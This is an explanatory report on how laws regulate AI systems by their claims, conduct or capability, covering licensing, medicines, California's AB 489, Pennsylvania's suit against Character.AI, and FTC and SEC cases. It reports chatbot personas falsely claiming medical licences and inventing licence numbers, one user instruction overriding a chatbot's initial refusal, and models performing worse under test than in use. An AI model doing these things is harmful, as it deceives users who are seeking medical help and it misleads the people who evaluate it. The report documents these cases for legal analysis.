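# Regulating what AI systems claim to be versus what they do

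## Rules about claims, rules about conduct and rules about capability

Laws on artificial intelligence put duties on AI systems and on the companies that build, sell or run them. Each law needs a trigger, the fact that brings a particular system under it. The trigger can be a claim, as when an app calls itself a therapist or its maker advertises it as a replacement for a lawyer. It can be conduct, such as telling a particular person what dose of a drug to take. It can also be a capability, something the system could do even if it has never done it.

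Among human professionals, claims, conduct and capability usually went together. People who treated patients for a living, for example, called themselves doctors and had a doctor's training. But a general-purpose chatbot can routinely answer medical questions under a notice that it gives no medical advice, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to apply it based on the notice or the answers.

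A claim-based rule applies because of what a system or its maker says about the system. Such claims include titles, advertisements, stated purposes and self-descriptions. Medical device law, for instance, depends largely on the purpose for which a maker offers its software. A regulator enforcing a claim-based rule must produce the statement and link it to the company. If the rule bans only false statements, the regulator must also show that the statement was false, which is easy when software has called itself a licensed psychologist.

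A conduct-based rule applies because of what the system does, regardless of what anyone calls it. The evidence is the system's output, which the regulator has to show amounts to the activity the law names. Most of the argument is about whether it does. Real conversations drift from textbook information, such as "chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack", to a diagnosis, such as "you are having a heart attack".

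A capability-based rule applies to a system because of what it can do, even if nobody has said or done anything wrong. To apply the rule, the regulator needs a test result or, failing that, a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train the model.

Capability and conduct need separate evidence. Passing the bar exam shows that a chatbot can handle legal questions, but not whether it will draft an immigration filing for a stranger who asks. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested conduct in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They turned court decisions against unlicensed legal helpers into test conversations and recorded how 23 chatbots responded.

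### Title rules and practice rules

Professional licensing has long had separate rules for claims and conduct. Title rules are claim-based and reserve a name, such as "psychologist", for licence holders, while practice rules are conduct-based and reserve an activity, such as diagnosing illness.

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes the different ways American states combine these rules. A licence protects both the title and the work. State certification protects only the title, so anybody may do the job, but only people with the certificate may call themselves certified. These labels are unreliable, though. A "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a federally regulated nursing facility, so the certificate is really a licence.

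New York has both kinds of rule for medicine. The section of its Education Law that the New York State Senate publishes as *Definition of practice of medicine* defines the work as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain or physical condition. A companion section, *Practice of medicine and use of title "physician"* (2014), reserves that work and the word "physician" for the same people. According to the text that the New York State Education Department publishes, practising without a licence is a class E felony, while using a protected title without authority is a class A misdemeanour. For either crime, a prosecutor has to prove only one prohibited act or one "holding out", which means presenting oneself to the public as qualified or licensed to do certain work.

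Rules about professional practice often include a rule about claims. The same sentence of New York law that punishes unlicensed practice also punishes holding oneself out as a practitioner, and just as severely. California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, as reproduced by Public.Law, similarly covers both a person who diagnoses or prescribes without a certificate and one who merely advertises as treating the sick.

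Elsewhere, rules about titles are clearly separate from rules about conduct. In France, according to *Protected Professional Titles Worldwide*, from the therapist directory TherapyRoute, anyone may work with psychological methods as long as they do not call themselves a *psychologue*. Germany restricts both the title and the work, but through separate laws, so some practitioners may legally treat patients without holding the title of psychotherapist.

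Nebraska has a test, which the National Governors Association quotes, for when a state should reserve an occupation's work as well as its name. It requires that the work could cause serious harm, that nobody can closely supervise the practitioners, that the law can clearly define the scope of practice, and that the acts involved are not mostly in the public domain. Medical chatbots fit the first two conditions well but the other two badly, because much of what a chatbot tells a worried user might also come from a friend or a library book.

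Title rules also have critics. A 2015 White House report on licensing recommended them as "a less restrictive means of providing consumers with information". Sandefur (2015) replied in *White House licensing report* that the recommendation was unconstitutional because such laws forbid people to describe their own trade without prior approval. *Who's Misleading Whom?*, a study of titling laws, questions whether occupational titles mislead the public at all. If they do not, a title rule mainly protects the profession.

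### Medicines in the European Union: presentation or function

Either a seller's claims about a substance or the substance's function is enough to bring it under European medicines law. Under Directive 2001/83, the EU's basic statute on medicines for people, a substance is a medicinal product if a seller presents it as treating or preventing disease. It is also one if people may use it to restore, correct or modify the body's functions through a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action, or to make a diagnosis. Lawyers call these the presentation limb and the function limb.

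Each limb covers products that the other would miss. A sugar pill sold as a cure for cancer does nothing to the body, so only the presentation limb covers it. A capsule of a strong heart drug labelled "food supplement" carries no medical claim, but the function limb covers it. Rewording the label takes the sugar pill outside the statute, but the capsule is still covered.

The limbs also require different proof. The Court of Justice of the EU requires scientific evidence for function. Its 2009 Hecht-Pharma judgment, which IPPT published under the heading *A product is a medicinal product if it restores, corrects or modifies*, held that the directive does not apply to a product merely because it might be a medicine by function; someone has to establish that scientifically. The court added that how people use a product, how widely it sells, how familiar it is and what risks it carries remain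 relevant. In January 2023, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports, the court held that a product whose main mode of action nobody has established can be neither a medicinal product by function nor a medical device. Such a product can be a medicinal product only by presentation, which a regulator can start to assess from the packet.

When a product might be either a medicine or something else, such as a cosmetic, medicines law takes precedence. The Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) explains that a regulator may use this tie-break only after showing that the product meets one of the two limbs of the definition of a medicine.

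The EU has just rewritten its pharmaceutical law and kept this definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) reported the European Parliament's final approval on 25 November 2026. In the compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a medicinal product is still any substance that meets "at least one of the following conditions", which are presentation and function. The old directive still matters for now, because the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives a transition period until 2028.

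The approach carries over to software only partly. Every capsule in a batch has the same contents, so a laboratory can test the batch by analysing one. But a chatbot's answer depends on the question, its wording, the model version and the operator's instructions, so a function test for chatbots has to use a sample of answers.

### Three chatbots and a chest pain

Suppose a man tells three chatbots, all built on the same model, that he has had a tight pain in his chest since the morning.

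The doctor chatbot says it is a doctor, diagnoses a heart condition and tells the user how much of a particular drug to take. The disclaimer chatbot gives the same diagnosis and dose under a line reading "I am an AI. This is not medical advice." That line is a disclaimer, a statement that a product is not a certain thing or that nobody should rely on it as one. The referral chatbot shows the same line but gives the user the address of a clinic instead of a diagnosis and dose.

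| Does the rule catch it? | Doctor chatbot | Disclaimer chatbot | Referral chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-based: no false professional titles | Yes | No | No |
| Conduct-based: no individual diagnosis or prescription | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability-based: duties for any model that can diagnose and prescribe in a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim-based and conduct-based rules disagree only about the disclaimer chatbot. The man's medical position is the same as with the doctor chatbot, except that the disclaimer may affect how willing he is to take the pills. The capability-based rule covers the referral chatbot because it would start prescribing within hours if its operator changed its instructions. If it had run on a small model that failed the capability test, that rule would not have covered it either.

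New York's legislature has moved between the first two kinds of rule in the table. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill from April of that year, would have barred the owner of a chatbot from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would have been no defence. This conduct-based rule would have covered both the doctor chatbot and the disclaimer chatbot.

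The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, objected in its memo of 28 April 2026, *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, that the bill covered products that had never claimed any credentials. It asked lawmakers to target impersonation instead and to consider a safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. To qualify, a chatbot would have to identify itself as AI, claim no licence and send users to a professional for definitive advice. The disclaimer chatbot would qualify by adding one sentence to its disclaimer, even if it still gave a dose. A safe harbour like this turns a conduct-based rule back into a claim-based one.

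Four weeks later the New York State Senate amended the bill so that an operator may not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a practitioner, real or fictitious. The revised text would still cover the doctor chatbot, but probably not the disclaimer chatbot. However, it still refers to the crime of unlicensed practice, and a court might have to decide whether prescribing in a doctor's manner is a kind of impersonation. The bill has not passed; LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows it going to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026.

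### The boilerplate objection in three steps

The disclaimer chatbot is also the whole case against claim-based rules in miniature. According to the boilerplate objection, such rules change only the wording around a product and leave its behaviour as it was. Put that way it sounds like a single claim, but it contains three, and each could be false while the others hold:

1. Firms respond to the rule by changing only the wording.
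2. The system's output stays the same.
3. Users act as they did before.

Evidence against step 1 would be a firm that responded to a claim-based rule by doing more than editing text, such as retraining its model, removing a feature, applying for a licence or leaving the market. Some changes of this kind are documented. Escher and colleagues point to the published principles that the AI company Anthropic sets for its models. The 2023 version instructed the model to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer. The 2026 version compares the model to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. This is a change to the product and not only to its small print, but it favours giving more advice, and no claim-based rule prompted it.

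The same audit is useful here because step 2 requires repeated measurement of the output itself. The team took 65 cases from 33 state and federal courts, in fields such as immigration and foreclosure. For each case, they wrote a first-person account of the client's trouble, followed by requests that would lead an unlicensed helper into practicing law. They ran these through models released between 2023 and 2026 and classified 26,910 responses, of which 58.4% contained what courts have treated as unlicensed practice. Newer models gave more such advice and referred users to lawyers less often.

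So output can change a great deal within three years, and it did while few states had updated their rules on unlicensed practice to address chatbots. A difference in a product before and after a new law may therefore not be due to the law. A fair test of step 2 would put the same questions to comparable systems that the law did not cover. It would also need to allow for side effects, since a firm that adds "you are not a doctor" to a chatbot's hidden instructions has changed only wording but may still make the chatbot more cautious.

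The natural way to test step 3 is an experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the same answer with or without a disclaimer, or with or without a doctor's title, and record what they do next. They would need to record actions because someone could correctly recall that the chatbot was not a doctor and still take the dose. If a disclaimer made people trust the answer more, step 3 would be false and the case for claim-based rules would be weaker.

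### Reasons for and against each trigger

Claim-based rules are the easiest to enforce and to obey. One screenshot may prove a violation, and a firm can comply by deleting a sentence. Conduct-based rules are harder to enforce and to obey because someone has to distinguish information from advice. A critic complained in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* that the original New York bill left courts to guess where information ends and advice begins. Capability-based rules need good tests and access to the model. Counting training computation is far simpler, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

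Under American free speech law, a ban on falsely claiming a licence is fairly easy to defend, but compulsory warnings are less secure. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users of possible inaccuracy. She objected that it would also have covered artistic and expressive content and might have breached constitutional protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Conduct-based rules are harder to defend because advice is itself speech. A capability-based rule can apply before the system has interacted with anyone, so it is less directly tied to the content of any conversation.

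Claim-based rules carry the greatest risk of evasion because an operator can change a system's label without changing what it does, as the disclaimer chatbot illustrates. Relabeling a system does not exempt it from a conduct-based rule, though an operator can try phrasing advice as general information. Under capability-based rules, developers can train a model to just below a computation limit, and a model may do worse in a test than in use.

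Claim-based rules do the least to block useful help, since a chatbot may keep answering once it stops claiming a professional title. Conduct-based rules can take answers away from people who have no doctor or lawyer to ask. They may also restrict professionals. The Business Council of New York State feared that the original bill would apply to a physician who uses AI to draft clinical notes. Capability-based rules burden every strong model, including one whose users want only recipes.

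## Bans on false professional titles and false advertising

Since 1 January 2026, California has banned AI systems from passing themselves off as licensed health professionals. The ban, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), relies on the lists of forbidden words already in the state's laws governing doctors, dentists and other licensed health professions. It makes those lists enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the words.

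Section 2054 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a misdemeanour for someone without a medical certificate to put "doctor", "physician", "Dr." or "M.D." on a sign, business card, letterhead or advertisement, all of which carry fixed text written in advance. AB 489 had to go further, so it extends the older bans on false titles to terms in the "advertising or functionality" of an AI system. The bill does not define "functionality", but the word would mean little if it did not cover what a chatbot writes to its users.

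The bill also adds a ban of its own. No term, letter or phrase may indicate or imply that a natural person with a health licence is providing the AI's care, advice, reports or assessments. The old and new bans overlap only in part. On a plain reading, they would apply to four sample replies as follows:

| Chatbot's reply | Falsely implies a licence | Implies that a licensed human is answering |
|---|---|---|
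| "I'm a psychologist, licensed in California." | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm an AI with a California psychology licence." | Yes | No |
| "I've lived pieces of this too." | No | No |
| "You have depression. Ask for 50 mg of sertraline." | No | No |

The third reply is a real line from a chatbot therapist, quoted in *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report from two American consumer groups on companion chatbots as mental health support. Another line it quotes is "Forget the professional advice for a moment". Sentences like these suggest a human confidant who has suffered too, and they may sway a lonely user more than a job title would. AB 489 does not cover them unless the persona's name or description implies that it is licensed.

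The fourth reply contains a diagnosis and a dose but no title, so AB 489 does not prohibit it. A board that wanted to stop it would have to use California's practice rule, which reserves diagnosing and prescribing for certificate holders. The bill preserves the boards' power to use such remedies.

AB 489 does not require a disclaimer or treat one as a defence. A disclaimer could still matter in a dispute, because the new ban depends on what a phrase implies. For example, "Your care team has reviewed this" may be less likely to imply human review if it appears under a banner reading "AI-generated".

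### Who enforces AB 489

Each profession's licensing board enforces the bill and may ask a court for an injunction or restraining order. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot's violations can increase with the number of conversations it has. If a persona claimed a licence in 1% of 45,000 conversations, its operator would have committed at least 450 violations.

The California Board of Psychology's advisory, *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the new law broadly. It lists "clinical terminology" among the things that could mislead a consumer, and it treats an AI's use of a protected title as unlicensed practice. The board says it may examine websites, advertising, telehealth platforms and chatbots, and that its tools are cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline. Because a software company has no licence to lose, formal discipline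 is a less serious threat to it than to a psychologist, and the board would have to rely mainly on letters, citations and the courts.

While the bill was pending, the law firm Epstein Becker Green warned developers that they would have to remove icons and phrasing that suggested licensed care, and that marketing such as "doctor-level" or "clinician-guided" would become riskier. The enacted text mentions only terms, letters and phrases, so a stethoscope icon is probably safe, but the warning about marketing looks sound. Designers and copywriters could make all these changes while engineers left the model's medical answers as they were, which is the kind of compliance the boilerplate objection predicts.

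Oregon's law is blunter, barring any "nonhuman entity" from using a professional nursing title (National Law Review, *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist*, 2026). An Oregon regulator has less need to argue about what users inferred from the word "nurse". Both states' laws restrict only what a system is called, whereas *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states that restrict the therapy itself.

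### Titles that a model makes up

A company can read an advertisement before publishing it, but a chatbot often claims to be licensed only when a user asks, and it may answer the next user differently.

Role-playing platforms make this harder because the company shares authorship with its users. The company supplies the model, one user writes a persona, another user talks to it, and the model writes whatever suits the character. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, an investigation for the news organisation Spotlight PA, White (2026) quotes Kindroid, which runs one of these platforms. Kindroid wrote that when a user asks a physician character for its licence number, the model produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role". It would invent a patient history in the same way. The model has no access to the medical board's register, so it could not look up a real number even if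 the character had one.

The easiest way for an operator to intervene is to search persona descriptions for words such as "psychiatrist" and delete the matches, but a user can still type "you are a doctor" after the conversation has started. To act on the output itself, an operator could instruct or train the model to drop the role whenever someone asks about its credentials, or run a second program that blocks licence claims before they reach the user.

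Bans on false professional titles can also interfere with legitimate fiction. Someone writing a hospital drama with a chatbot wants the surgeon character to speak convincingly, which can include claiming to hold a medical licence. The operator's software has to judge the whole conversation to distinguish that user from one asking about a real illness, because the chatbot's claim could be worded identically in both cases.

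This complicates step 1 of the boilerplate objection, that firms respond to a claim-based rule by changing only the wording around a product. Here the forbidden wording is part of the product's behaviour. A notice at the top of the screen does not stop the model from inventing a licence number, so an operator must change what the model writes to comply. The required change is narrow, though, because the model can still give the same diagnosis as long as it stops describing itself as a doctor.

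### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, maker of the role-playing platform Character.AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the suit a "first of its kind enforcement action" by a governor.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with a government email address and created a character to talk through. A search for "psychiatry" returned many personas. The investigator chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", and reported feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time.

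The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. The investigator asked whether it could do the assessment itself to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was fully registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, the chatbot said it was licensed there too and had worked in Philadelphia for a while. It gave its licence number as PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

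By 17 April 2026, Emilie had received about 45,500 user interactions. Many users may never have asked about its credentials, so this figure measures the persona's reach rather than the number of false licence claims. The persona's public description gave a title but did not mention a licence. The details that made the lie convincing came up in conversation, so a company employee who reviewed only the description would not have seen them.

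Character.AI's users have created more than eighteen million characters, according to the complaint. At one minute per description, an employee would need 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work, to read them all. The employee would still not know what the characters say when someone asks for a licence number.

#### A practice rule that rests on holding out

The state brings a single count under the section of its Medical Practice Act that makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to practise it, without a licence. That section regulates practice, but the state describes the offence as allowing a character to converse with the public "while the character holds itself out as a licensed medical doctor", and most of the facts in the complaint concern what Emilie claimed to be.

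The complaint describes little medical conduct. Emilie raised the possibility of depression, offered an assessment and said it could judge whether medication would help, but it did not name a drug or a dose. If it had done the same while describing itself as an AI program, Pennsylvania would have had to argue that suggesting depression and offering a questionnaire amount to practising medicine. That argument would also apply to a great many health apps and general chatbots. Pennsylvania does not have to make it because Emilie falsely claimed to be licensed.

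The suit relies on a law that has been in force for decades rather than on an AI statute, as Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out. An old law can be used without waiting for the legislature. But California's AB 489 names developers and deployers as the responsible parties, while Pennsylvania's act refers to "any person" who practises medicine, so the court may have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its model plays a doctor invented by a user.

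#### The company's defence

Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that someone who has been told an interaction is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

Reliance would be central if a patient were suing for damages, but it matters less here because the Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. The disclaimer may help the company more on the prior question of whether a fictional character holds itself out as anything. An actor playing a surgeon on television can legally claim to be one, but does not discuss a viewer's own symptoms or confirm a licence number on request. Emilie discussed the symptoms the investigator reported and, when asked, falsely claimed to have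 a Pennsylvania licence.

The physician Jennifer Kraschnewski, whom White interviewed, doubted that such disclaimers get through to users.

#### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies then filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but American law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, and Pennsylvania is seeking an order to stop, not money. The harder problem for the state is that such an order may not bind whoever buys the app.

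Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general notified the court of their concerns, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions they want any buyer to accept, including the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy. They also warned that its voluntary restrictions on minors' chats could be "rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". The notice refers to the Pennsylvania suit, in which the allegations were still unproven.

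On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million and reports that state regulators were pushing back ahead of a December court hearing. What happens to Emilie's successors may therefore depend more on the terms of the sale than on a judgment about medical practice.

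### Other chatbots with the same question

About a month after the suit, Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's method on other chatbots. According to White, a reporter used articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. On each, the reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to create one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

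Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when a reporter asked. One Talkie character, "Dr. Jenna", had more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested that depression might be causing the symptoms described to it, said it had practised for five years and gave "12345" as its licence number.

Replika's character at first said that it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider, as a regulator would want. The reporter then told the character that it was a doctor, and it gave a licence number. One instruction from the user was therefore enough to override the model's initial, if limited, tendency to refuse.

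ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed when tested in the same way. This is evidence that developers can build a capable chatbot that does not invent a medical licence whenever a user invites it to. But the test was a journalist's spot check that did not measure how often each system would fail over many attempts, and the general chatbots might still claim a licence in a more elaborate role-play. The results are better evidence that the problem extends beyond Character.AI than of how the products rank.

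The companies' replies partly support the boilerplate objection. Kindroid pointed to its terms of service, which say its products do not offer medical advice. Replika said it had never offered itself as a medical service but had "taken measures" to address valid concerns from the Pennsylvania suit. It did not describe the measures, and its chatbot had still supplied a false number. But a month-old lawsuit against a competitor is weak pressure, and a company that expected a penalty for each false claim might do more.

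*Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025) tested whether AI models given professional personas would disclose that they were AI when questioned about their expertise. The study ran 19,200 trials on sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI in 30.8% of first answers, compared with 3.5% for models playing a neurosurgeon.

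Disclosure rates also varied greatly between models, from 2.8% to 73.6%. Model size explained little of this variation, so regulators cannot count on the problem fading as developers release larger models. The spread suggests that disclosure depends on choices developers make in training, which a law can influence. Diep tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add, so the rates for particular apps may differ.

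Failing to admit to being an AI is also different from claiming a licence. A model that stays in character as a neurosurgeon has probably done both, but one that dodges the question of whether it is an AI may have done neither in the sense that AB 489 requires. An audit for enforcement would need to score the two separately.

### DoNotPay and the duty to have evidence

Advertising law is easier to apply, because a company writes its own advertisements and they remain available as evidence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, polices deceptive advertising in most industries. Its most useful tool against AI companies is the substantiation doctrine, which requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before the advertisement runs.

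The doctrine treats an advertisement as two statements. "Our software drafts contracts as well as a lawyer" describes the software and implies that the company has grounds for the claim. If the company has never checked, the implied statement is false, even if the software later turns out to be excellent. The FTC can therefore win by showing that the company lacked evidence, without proving how good the software is.

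How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of testing it, and how much proof experts in the field would think reasonable. The possible consequences call for more evidence when a company claims its product can replace a lawyer, because a defective court filing can make someone lose a home or a case.

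The leading example is DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers that they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time". In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The company had also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address, a feature that the FTC said did not work as advertised.

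The final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement and the limits of its legal features. It also prohibits the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

The order did not require DoNotPay to improve its documents or stop producing them. The company could comply by dropping the comparison with lawyers and selling the same service under a more modest description. Only if it wanted to use its old slogan again would it have to run the tests it had skipped, and perhaps fix the problems they revealed.

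In January 2023, DoNotPay's founder, Joshua Browder, was preparing to have the company's AI feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. He called this off, saying that state bar officials had threatened prosecution for unlicensed practice. The threat was based on a rule about conduct, and it affected the company more than the FTC's later order did. It stopped a planned use of the product without a court judgment, while the order restricted what the company could say about the product.

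### AI washing

AI companies also make claims to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets and investment advisers, brought two early cases over AI washing on 18 March 2024. Both were against investment advisers that had advertised AI they did not have.

Delphia, a firm in Toronto, told clients and the public between 2019 and 2023 that it used their data to make its AI smarter. It said the AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia had none of the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and promised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found both claims false. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Both accepted a censure and an order not to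 commit further violations. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

The orders let the firms choose how to make their statements true. Delphia could have built the system it had described, but deleting the description was quicker. Deleting it changed the information clients had when they decided whether to stay, but not how well their money was invested.

The SEC's marketing rule also bars investment advisers from advertising a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it when the SEC asks. This gives a firm's compliance department a reason to ask the engineers what the AI does before the marketing department writes about it.

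In later cases, the alleged lie was the reverse of Emilie's, with human workers presented as software. Presto Automation sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice and said that it eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found in January 2025 that most orders had needed human help, and that for a time Presto had not disclosed that another company's technology powered the system. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not require it to use more or fewer human workers. It imposed no penalty, partly because of the company's cooperation and poor finances.

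In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought fraud charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on the app. The authorities alleged that contract workers, many of them in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero. Shoppers received their purchases either way, but investors had paid for software that could serve another million customers at little extra cost, which a team of contractors could not do.

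These cases fit the second step of the boilerplate objection, that the system's output stays the same. But the objection does not work as a criticism of securities law, which is meant to give investors accurate information, not to correct the trades or the takeaway orders. It is stronger when lawmakers offer a ban on false claims as protection against bad medical or legal advice.

### What bans on false claims achieve

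A ban on false licence claims can remove a specific harm. People use credentials to decide how far to trust advice they cannot check, and they take a licence number to mean that a board has examined the adviser and can punish mistakes. Neither is true when a model has made up the number. A user who learns this may still take the advice, but no longer because of the supposed licence.

Regulators can also act before anyone is harmed. Pennsylvania did not have to prove that Emilie had harmed any of the people behind those 45,500 interactions. AB 489 likewise makes using a prohibited term a violation in itself. By contrast, a patient suing for damages would normally have to show an injury and trace it to the chatbot, which is difficult when the conversation was private and the patient was already ill.

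The duty to substantiate goes furthest towards changing a product, because a company that responsibly tests a robot lawyer will find out where it fails. But the duty applies only to companies that make a claim. A company that advertises its chatbot as a lawyer's equal needs evidence, while a competitor that offers the same model as a "general assistant", and lets users discover that it drafts lawsuits, has no such comparison to substantiate.

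General chatbots that claim no medical licence, like those in Spotlight PA's test, likewise fall outside a ban on false titles, so a user who gets a wrong diagnosis from one has no remedy under it. Kraschnewski, who co-authored a May 2026 study of common language models, told White that physicians had judged the models' diagnoses accurate only about 76% of the time. Kraschnewski said this error rate was more than double that of an average doctor.

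## How a maker's stated purpose decides whether health software is a medical device

A chatbot that never claims to hold a licence can still be regulated as a medical device. In the United States and the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Depending on the risk, the maker may have to show that the product is safe and works before selling it, keep a documented quality system and report injuries afterwards. A maker that sells the same code for another purpose may have none of these duties.

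American law calls this purpose the intended use, and EU law calls it the intended purpose. Both tests start with the maker's claims, but the American test gives regulators more room to also consider how the maker designed the product and what the maker knows about how people use it.

### Intended use in American law

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, has a regulation on how to establish that intention, 21 CFR 801.4. Applying the text in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) takes four steps:

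1. Identify who is legally responsible for the product's labelling. That person's or company's intention counts, and the user's does not.
2. Look for "objective intent", which means what the outward evidence shows, whatever the maker privately had in mind.
3. Collect the evidence. It includes labels, advertisements and other statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it.
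4. Ask what the maker knows. If people use the product for an unadvertised purpose and the maker is aware of it, that can also be evidence of intent.

Suppose a company sells a "mood bracelet" with electrodes that record the heart's electrical activity, and sells it mostly through cardiology clinics. Even if the label makes no medical claim and every advertisement is about moods, the FDA could treat the electrodes and the sales through clinics as evidence that the company intends a medical use.

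Under an exception to the fourth step, a firm does not acquire a new intended use solely because it knows that doctors are using its device in an unapproved way. The exception covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only use by health care providers. As worded, it does not protect a maker who knows that patients ask its unauthorised chatbot for diagnoses.

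None of this requires the FDA to overrule a maker's words. The regulation lists what "may" show intent but doesn't say how much each kind of evidence counts, so strong evidence from design and use could outweigh a disclaimer, while weak evidence might not. According to Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), the FDA described its 2021 addition of "design or composition" to the text as a statement of existing policy.

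A general chatbot's design is ambiguous evidence of its maker's purpose. A model can discuss chest pain as well as recipes because both were in the text it learned from. A feature that imports a user's medical records is harder to explain without a health purpose.

Intended use can also change as a product moves down the supply chain. A distributor or seller who intends a different use from the original maker must supply labelling for that use. By the same logic, a start-up that uses a general model to build a "skin cancer checker" has its own intended use, even if the model's developer never mentioned that use.

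### The exemption for general wellness

In 2016, Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if its maker intends it for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that exemption. The exemption does not cover products other than software, but Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the agency achieves a similar result for them by choosing not to enforce the device rules.

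The FDA issued the revised wellness policy on 6 January 2026, together with new guidance on software for clinicians. The National Law Review reported that it did so without seeking public comment, after the Trump administration had promised to deregulate AI. The policy now covers some wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability without piercing the skin. According to McGuireWoods' *FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness Exception*, the maker must intend the measurements solely for wellness, and the device must meet criteria for low risk.

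Whether health software is a medical device depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. A watch that estimates blood pressure to show its owner the effect of exercise may be a wellness product. If the maker advertises the same estimate as a way to detect hypertension, the watch is a medical device. The sensor and the number on the screen are the same in both cases, and a worried owner is just as likely to read the number as a diagnosis.

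In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that analyses users' glucose data and writes personal wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

### The exemption for clinical decision support

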